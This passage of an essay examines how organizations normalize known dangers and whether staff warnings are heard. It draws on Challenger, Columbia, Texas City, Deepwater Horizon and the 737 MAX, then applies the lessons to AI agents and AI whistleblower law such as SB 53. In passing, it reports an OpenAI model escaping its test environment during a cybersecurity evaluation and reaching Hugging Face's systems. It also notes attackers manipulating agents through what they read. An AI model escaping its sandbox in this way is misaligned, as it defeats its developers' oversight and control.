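Some of the paperwork also looks like more than an honest mistake. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. The lack of a backup violated a NASA rule, which officials waived in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers indicated that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem, although nobody had solved it. When the commission's chairman asked Brian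 Russell, who had drafted the request, why it made sense to close the problem, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

Normalization explains the years before the accident better than the night before it. From 1981 to 1985, many engineers and managers came to accept the same damage for the same stated reasons. That night, the engineers recognized that the conditions were outside anything they had accepted and said so. Customer pressure seems necessary to explain why their managers overruled them. But the earlier flights had made overruling them easier, because after so many safe returns with damaged rings, the engineers had to explain why this flight would be different.

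People can also normalize a danger while describing it accurately. From December 1982, NASA's list of critical parts gave "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" as the effect of a joint failing. So the worries of SailPoint's respondents don't rule out normalization at their companies.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

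Few other cases offer such a direct numerical comparison between staff and the people who decide. It came from documents and informal interviews, though, and the engineers disagreed with each other too. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance of failure from the shuttle's main engines:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
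| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers thought failure was about 33 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did, so engineers were not always pessimistic. Working for the company that made the product may have affected people's estimates as much as rank did.

The record of earlier rockets supported the pessimists. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that the probability of success with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were treating the level of safety a crew required as evidence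 that the shuttle had reached it.

Two of the space shuttle's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about one in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

### What 24 safe flights can prove

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose that each flight has the same probability p of disaster and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then

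(1 − p)^24

Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest risk reasonably consistent with this record, about 0.12. So 24 safe flights can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a 12% chance of disaster on each flight. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives approximately the same upper bound. It would take about 300 safe flights to lower that bound to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to lower it to management's figure.

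Successful flights are evidence that the risk is low, but 24 of them are only weak evidence. If the risk of failure on each flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, there is a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. If it is 1 in 100,000, as management thought, the chance is nearly 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore have ended up only 56% confident in management's. The engineers could reasonably have kept roughly the same opinion after all 24 flights succeeded.

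Counting a flight with a burned O-ring as an ordinary success discards the most useful data. NASA claimed the rings had a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack in a new bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

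Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion also gave false comfort. It was based partly on a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points were twice as high as the curve. Feynman concluded that because of this scatter alone, erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

### Near misses feel like successes

Most people seem to judge a near miss much as they judge a success, even though only chance prevented a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar after a success and a near miss, and clearly different after a failure. An organization that uses such ratings to decide promotions rewards people for being lucky.

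Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do. They asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a severe sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. They gave everyone data about failures, but told only some participants about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. About 75% of the people who knew about the near misses drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later published these figures in *Harvard Business Review*.

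Some of this difference could be sensible. If the 40% is only an estimate, surviving several storms is a reason to lower it, since a rover that faced a 40% risk in each storm would get through three only about 22% of the time. But Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that people feel safer after near misses because these look like successes.

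Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes the same effect in research on floods and hurricanes, where both members of the public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions after a near miss.

It doesn't always happen, however. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and struck North Carolina instead. The researchers found no evidence that the false alarm had made people ignore the warning for the next hurricane, Fran.

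How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. In research that Schneier (2015) describes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose an AI agent sends a large payment to the wrong account, and the payment fails only because the account is closed. Someone is more likely to fix the agent if the incident report reads "we would have lost $80,000 if the account had been open" than if it reads "no funds lost", which encourages the finance department to carry on.

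### Why the pattern returned with Columbia

NASA made many changes after *Challenger*. According to Vaughan, it recorded anomalies so that engineers could follow them over time, opened the whole readiness review to engineers and gave astronauts a say in the final launch decision. It also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle. The commission had called for an independent safety office with direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

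On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and the shuttle had kept returning. A few days after the accident, program manager Ron Dittemore said "We were comfortable with it" as he held up a piece of foam of about the same size and discounted it as a probable cause.

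NASA received a warning about foam 12 years before it lost *Columbia*. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell recalls delivering a report in December 1990 about problems with the foam and with poorly bonded tiles, which protected the shuttle from heat. The report put the risk of an accident caused by the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk. It didn't predict exactly what happened to *Columbia*, where the foam hit a panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile.

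The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident compared it with *Challenger* and found few organizational differences. This finding is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff. But her explanation for why the failures recurred is plausible. The reforms mostly changed procedures and replaced individual managers, while the White House and Congress continued to set budgets that made it hard to stop flying. Budget decisions also undid some of the improvements.

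### Does the theory fit every accident?

Investigators who know that an accident happened can easily find warnings that came before it. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that rare accidents provide little data to learn from and that signs of danger can be ambiguous. The space shuttle had anomalies in many parts on every mission, so the engineers who examined burned O-rings were also dealing with many other problems.

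Researchers' choice of cases makes it hard to tell how dangerous it is to tolerate a known fault. Suppose an agency tolerates 100 known faults for ten years, and two of them cause disasters. A researcher who studies only the two disasters will find that people had grown used to the fault in both cases, but will miss the 98 faults that never hurt anyone. Estimating the danger would require studying those 98 as well, but there are few studies of standards that slipped and then recovered, or that slipped without doing any harm.

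Feynman's appendix describes a possible example, the repeated cracking of turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, roughly, NASA could approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. NASA then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Later it let one set of blades run for as long as it had taken the earliest cracks to appear, and stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke. This looks very much like what happened to the O-rings, but no blade had broken off. Feynman conceded that it might be reasonable to treat the cracks as a maintenance problem, and a redesign seemed to have stopped the cracking.

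The engines as a whole were also getting more reliable. Of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 came in the first half of that time. Under the same pressure to launch, the agency was fixing many faults while it came to accept others, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

Engineers often have good reasons to relax a limit, so not every relaxed limit is deviant. One way to tell the difference is to check whether they said in advance what would change their minds. Thiokol had predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion. After a flight with 0.171 inches, NASA found an explanation and kept flying, although it was already clear in the summer of 1985 that the prediction had failed.

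### Are companies normalizing unreliable AI agents?

In an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025, Johann Rehberger argues that the same thing is happening with AI. Language model output is unreliable, especially if an attacker can influence what the model reads, yet more and more systems let agents take consequential actions based on it. This usually goes well, and vendors gradually relax or skip human oversight because, in Rehberger's words, "it worked last time."

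The calculation for safe flights also applies to an agent that makes payments. Suppose it makes 100 payments a day and has no serious errors in its first month, or about 3,000 payments. The 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1% per payment. At that rate, it could still make about 36 serious errors over the next year.

Deliberate attacks make a clean record even less informative. Nobody chose when NASA's O-rings would fail, but an attacker can ignore an agent while it's summarizing meetings and wait until it controls a bank account. A company that has gone a year without a successful attack may have good defenses, or nobody may have tried very hard.

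If Rehberger is right, organizations will relax their precautions as they gain experience. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Buyers were using more AI, but most developers in Stack Overflow's survey still trusted it only under certain conditions. The survey's trust question had changed since 2025, so the answers can't show whether developers were becoming less cautious. And at least one frontier lab did pause training during 2026 after an incident with its own model.

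NASA began with a standard of no erosion and drifted away from it, whereas many of the companies in SailPoint's survey had no policy for AI agents to drift from. Those companies may be just as exposed, but the cause is closer to haste than to normalization. Rehberger's argument fits best where a company once required human approval and then dropped it.

Willison asked whether anyone would care about this kind of attack when none had yet caused economic harm large enough to make headlines. Insurers that were excluding AI from their policies already did. They were protecting themselves rather than the public, but they are better placed than a single company to notice a rare danger. A company with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious breach each year would wait 1,000 years, on average, to experience one, while an insurer covering 10,000 such companies would see about ten a year.

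## Do staff tell those who decide, and does it help?

Managers can't compare thousands of firms as an insurer can, so they depend more on their staff to warn them about rare dangers, but staff may stay silent.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and more inclined to speak up first.

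The theory predicts that employees who think their company's technology is dangerous will often leave if other jobs are easy to find. It also predicts that those who care most will tend to leave first, which deprives the organization of its most persuasive critics. If the five most worried members of a 20-person safety team resign, the next staff survey will show less concern, even though the technology is just as dangerous. Being able to leave also gives employees' objections some of their force, because a boss has more reason to listen to someone who could join a competitor.

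Exit works less well against a danger to everyone. A researcher who resigns over the risk of extinction still faces that risk, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad toaster. Hirschman saw that in such cases it can be rational to stay and keep arguing, even in an organization that is doing harm. He also saw how easily this becomes an excuse, and discussed US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign.

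Some employees resist without leaving or speaking up. In a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy, Fortune reported. Some refused to use the tools, and some tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. A manager who sees only the poor results may conclude that staff need more training.

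### Why people keep quiet

An employee who is deciding whether to raise a concern faces a smaller version of the company's own decision. Speaking up makes sense if

q × V > c

where q is the chance that it changes the decision, V is how much the employee values that change, and c is the personal cost. Strangers who would benefit from a safer product don't appear in the formula, except as far as the employee cares about them.

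Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that whole workforces can come to believe that speaking up about problems isn't worth the effort and is dangerous. In the formula, the first belief is a low q and the second a high c. They traced both beliefs to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that dissent is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions and leave staff few ways to report bad news upward. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how common this is.

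Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) then interviewed 40 employees from several industries. About 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and many also thought speaking up would do no good. But the concerns were often about matters like pay or a colleague's competence. With only 40 interviews, the true share could have been anywhere from about 71% to 93%, even if the sample had been random.

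Some of the fear of speaking up may be mistaken. James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) studied "implicit voice theories", beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely test. For example, people believe that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, that they mustn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences. Staying silent also keeps the beliefs from being tested, because people never find out how the boss would have reacted.

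The belief about solid data is especially harmful when the danger is rare. An engineer who suspects that an attacker could trick the company's payment agent has no losses to show until someone does it. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the *Challenger* launch.

Each person may also misjudge what the others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that the others don't. Suppose eight of the ten people in a meeting are worried about a new agent, and each will speak only if at least three others seem worried too. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence to mean that the others are calm. The eight are as worried at the end as they were at the start, whereas the firms in an information cascade can sincerely change their minds.

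Even a company's directors can keep their doubts to themselves. James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of US companies and found that they tended to underestimate how much their fellow directors shared their doubts about the company's strategy. On boards where directors underestimated this more, they were less likely to voice their doubts, and poorly performing companies were less likely to change strategy.

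An anonymous poll within the team would be an easy remedy if everyone sees the result. Industry surveys like SailPoint's can't replace it, because a worried employee can read that 96% of security professionals share the concern and still assume that their teammates are among the other 4%.

Managers can also lower c by making it safe to ask questions and admit mistakes, which researchers call psychological safety. This doesn't necessarily slow adoption. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) went back to their consulting-firm survey and found that people who felt safer were more likely to use AI, although among those who already used it, feeling safe didn't predict how often or for how long. The study didn't measure whether anyone had raised a concern about AI. Still, it suggests that a company can't assume its AI users would keep quiet about problems, or that its quiet employees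 are content.

### The 82% of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% cited fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of many AI workers' pay.

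The key takeaways in Mousicos's article give percentages but not the number of people surveyed or how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier labs or anyone who works at a company with a chatbot. Without a sample size and a recruitment method, readers can't treat the 82% as an estimate for any particular group.

The question is also broader than the headline. Someone who noticed a sales demonstration exaggerating a product's accuracy and said nothing would count, and so would someone who kept quiet in the meeting but emailed the boss afterward.

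The Movchan figure is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in ordinary firms more than 20 years earlier. Their question was even broader, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the Movchan figure is not evidence that AI workers are unusually silent.

Questions about whether something has ever happened also produce high figures easily. Suppose every worker has had 35 concerns, with a 95% chance of raising each one. About 83% of workers (1 − 0.95^35) would then have stayed quiet at least once, and about 53% more than once. Those are almost exactly Movchan's figures, even though these workers raise nearly all their concerns. Other patterns could produce the same numbers, including one where a minority never says anything. A more informative survey would ask about the most serious concern each person had in the past year, and whether anyone with authority heard about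 it.

Other surveys find fear less common. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes research by Writer in which 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten didn't feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior internally because they feared retaliation. These employees mostly use AI rather than build it, and Writer sells a product that competes with the tools that went wrong.

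AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, and Coventry University have designed a survey that would come closer to answering the question. It is open only to staff of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. It includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, but readers will at least know which workforce the results describe.

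Employees can reasonably fear losing equity if they speak out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing, when he left, to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### Does speaking up change anything?

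The best evidence on internal reports comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), who obtained records of more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose staff used the reporting system one standard deviation more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

One explanation is that managers fixed problems before they reached court. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less, and the data can't fully separate these explanations. The reports cover everything from harassment to theft, and few were probably about a dangerous technology. Because the study looks only at harm that leads to lawsuits against the company, it can't show that internal reports reduce harm to outsiders that nobody sues over.

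Reports that get out of the company can expose things that managers would rather hide. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose job is to detect fraud. Employees had the advantage of coming across the evidence in their normal work.

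Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In successful cases under this law, the whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

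The study includes only frauds that came to light, so we can't use it to estimate how often employees knew and said nothing. It could also underestimate their role, since a journalist who got a secret tip from an employee might be credited with exposing the fraud. Fraud is also easier for a whistleblower to prove than a technological danger. Someone who forges an invoice has already broken the law, and a whistleblower can show the invoice to a judge, while a forecast that a model will escape its developers' control may be impossible to prove until it's too late.

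Staff who speak up can suffer serious consequences. Among the employees in the study who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Dyck and colleagues report that many said they wouldn't speak up again. But these are allegations from at most about 20 people in unusually large scandals. A much broader survey of federal employees in 2010, by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, found that about a third of those identified as the source of a report felt they had suffered reprisals or threats. Government workers have more job protection than most, so the figure for private companies could be higher. Neither study compares whistleblowers with similar colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom would have lost their jobs anyway.

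Public letters, such as the one that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024, spread the risk of speaking up over many people. They also counter pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues can see who else is worried. But they usually have to be vague, since the signatories can't publish confidential test results. Most readers also have no power over the decision.

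Resigning can make a warning harder to dismiss because the person gives up something to make it. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, September 2026) relayed a Semafor report that senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, motivated largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. That claim rests on unnamed sources, and recent cyber incidents had also alarmed lawmakers. The resignation also became news because the researcher explained it. When someone leaves without giving their real reason, decision-makers may learn nothing about the danger.

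Unlike colleagues and newspaper readers, regulators can order a company to act. Their ability to do so depends on whether the law gives them any power over the danger and whether an employee can safely tell them about it.

### When the danger isn't illegal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. An AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often can't point to a law the release would break. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen protections, give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and told the government would have had any protection. Federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to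 public health or safety only when they come from government employees.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

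SB 53 protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also meet the law's 50-person or $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

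Employees outside the covered group still have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, which now include violations of SB 53. That act requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who isn't protected for reporting a danger may therefore be protected for reporting the company's misleading statements about it.

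| Warning | Does SB 53 or California's general law protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the Attorney General that a model could help someone build a weapon that would kill hundreds | Yes, if the researcher has reasonable cause to believe it |
| The same researcher tells a newspaper | Not explicitly |
| A salesperson tells the Attorney General about the same danger | Probably not, unless the company has also broken a law |
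| A salesperson tells the Attorney General that the company failed to report a critical safety incident | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| A safety researcher warns that criminals could direct a model to carry out a $5 billion cyberattack | No, because people would be directing it |
| A contractor hired to test models gives any of these warnings | Generally not |

Excluding contractors matters because labs often hire them to look for dangerous behavior. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the California law included them. New York's whistleblower law covers contractors and protects warnings about a serious danger to even one person.

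SB 53's rules for internal reports may prove more useful than its rules for external ones. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, send monthly updates to those who do on what it is doing about them, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't see it. If a company follows these rules, the directors who receive the reports can't later claim that nobody told them.

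However, the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", while employees need only a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the anonymous channel. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim for retaliation. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, which might not take long in a small safety team.

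Companies and former employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal, as they did after OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, so the burden of proof can decide the case. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies. That seems too harsh, since a court can award legal fees and temporarily block retaliation, and according to LawAI, an employee can also sue for damages. The state's fine of up to $10,000 per violation is trivial, though, since it is at most 0.002% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to count as a large frontier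 developer.

A federal law could protect more people. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would protect AI workers who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Its sponsors, including Grassley, are three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill has no 50-person threshold, so a warning about the Hugging Face incident would have a better chance of qualifying. It would also bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

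The bill has made little progress by itself. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026, more than a year after its introduction. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats then blocked the defense bill over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*), and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Twin Cities News Talk, *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Policy Bill*, 2026). In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still writing to both chambers' armed services committees about the defense bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

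Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower section and the draft did not replace it, lab employees in California could lose their right to report dangers that aren't illegal.

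Even a strong law might not produce many more warnings. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 affected how often employees exposed fraud, although their data ended only two years later. Rewards seemed to work better, but they are hard to copy for AI because a disaster that hasn't happened leaves no stolen money to recover. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation. If California paid whistleblowers the same 15% to 30% share of the fine, they would get at most $300,000 for each violation, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo risked.

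## What happened when staff warned in other industries?

Better protection might produce more warnings, but organizations still have to act on them. In five well-documented cases, someone recorded what staff thought before anyone knew the outcome. These records are more reliable than memories after a disaster, when people can easily believe they saw it coming.

### Texas City: management agreed and changed little

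On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. Two months earlier, consultants from the Telos Group had given the refinery's leaders a report on its safety culture, based on a survey of 1,080 employees and 112 interviews. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and told managers they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the valves. Employees complained of poor equipment, understaffing, inadequate training and pressure to keep producing.

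The head of the refinery had commissioned the survey to learn the "brutal facts". The refinery head accepted the findings and summarized them for all the plant's supervisors on March 17, six days before the explosion. Two more senior BP executives had seen the main findings in February. The refinery's own safety plan, dated March 15, included a warning that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

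That last prediction was less specific than it sounds. Accidents had killed 23 workers at the site in about 30 years. At that rate, if deaths were independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been roughly two in three. But the plan did list equipment inspection and operators' skills among the main risks, and the Board found that both contributed to the explosion.

Management knew that staff were afraid, but not about some of the specific danger signs. The disaster began when workers restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in that tower had risen above the range of its level gauge, and the operators hadn't reported it. They seem to have come to see this as normal, much as engineers got used to burned O-rings before *Challenger*. Managers did know that the gauge and two other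 pieces of safety equipment were faulty, but they went ahead with the restart without repairing them.

Money explains part of the inaction. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The head of the refinery argued that this was too deep and got less than half of it restored, although the refinery had just made over $1 billion in profit, more than any other in BP. Managers could resist such cuts, at least in earlier years. When BP ordered a 25% cut in 1999, the head of another BP refinery considered it unsafe and didn't fully carry it out.

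BP also judged safety mostly by injury rates, which reflect common accidents such as falls and are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In the refinery's bonus formula, cost counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure was an injury rate that excluded deaths. Three people died at Texas City in 2004, yet the injury rate improved and BP raised the site's bonus scores. Its executives considered intervening further but didn't, because injuries were down. Employees had noticed the problem and thought managers were "too worried about seat belts".

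OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, could have intervened but was using a similar measure. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reported that the Chemical Safety Board criticized OSHA for failing to enforce its rule on preventing major chemical accidents at sites like Texas City. OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which would tend to steer inspectors away from a refinery with few injuries and failing equipment.

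### Deepwater Horizon: workers trusted the rig more than head office

Five years later, BP was leasing the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon from Transocean to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out on April 20, 2010, and the explosion killed eleven people (U.S. Coast Guard, *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*, 2011).

Transocean had asked Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and offshore equipment, to study its safety culture. According to the law firm Parker Waichman, two inspectors visited the rig from March 12 to 16 and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and interviews. The New York Times later obtained their confidential report. The newspaper's article, *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), described workers who often saw unsafe behavior and feared reprisals for reporting mistakes.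 Some thought equipment had become unreliable because drilling took priority over maintenance.

The inspectors' findings about trust were mixed. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes their conclusion that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action, if the problem was "within the immediate control of the rig." Workers were more afraid to raise problems that managers in Houston would have to fix. Fewer than half thought they could report an action that had created a risk, such as dropping an object from a height, without suffering for it. A worker might therefore have stopped a colleague from standing under a load but kept quiet about a worn-out part that only Houston could replace.

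In the survey, staff warned Transocean about maintenance and fear, but not about the well itself. On April 20, cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas, and the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem. Nobody could have predicted these failures from the survey. The complaints about maintenance may still have been relevant, because the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, also failed.

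The blowout came only 35 days after the survey ended, and there is little public evidence that Transocean changed anything on the rig in that time. The company may not have seen much reason to hurry, because the inspectors had also judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Executives could have taken reassurance from that part of the report.

### The 737 MAX: three warnings of different kinds

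One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Before the crashes, Boeing staff had recorded concerns about the design, the certification process and the factory.

The most specific warning was about the plane's design. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, says that Boeing engineers asked in June 2016 what MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, would do with false sensor data and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. Both were among the main problems in the first 737 MAX crash. The report concludes that the engineers' colleagues largely dismissed the questions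 or failed to deal with them adequately.

The second warning came from a survey Boeing ran of its certification staff in November 2016, four months before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX. More than 520 people took part. Some of them check Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement US regulators allow, so they answer to the regulator for their findings and to Boeing for their pay. Among these employees, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the investigation, add that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

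The 39% who reported undue pressure named heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role. Someone could face all of these and still approve a good design. The figure was a reason to check the staff's work more carefully, but not a reason to look at MCAS in particular.

When Congress asked about the survey in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. Knowing how to report pressure doesn't help much if 29% worry about what will happen when they do. Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company trained its managers on undue pressure and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. In June 2019 and March 2020, both after the second crash, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

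The third warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX. On June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, to say that workers were exhausted and skipping established procedures to keep up. Pierson recommended temporarily halting the production line. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but the two didn't meet for more than five weeks. By Pierson's account, when he said the military would stop in such a situation, Campbell answered that the military "is not a profit-making organization."

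Pierson retired early in August, and the first plane crashed in October. He then wrote to Muilenburg, spoke to Boeing's lawyers and, in February 2019, wrote to every member of the board. The board hadn't replied when the second plane crashed less than three weeks later. Boeing had kept raising production throughout, from 47 planes a month to 52.

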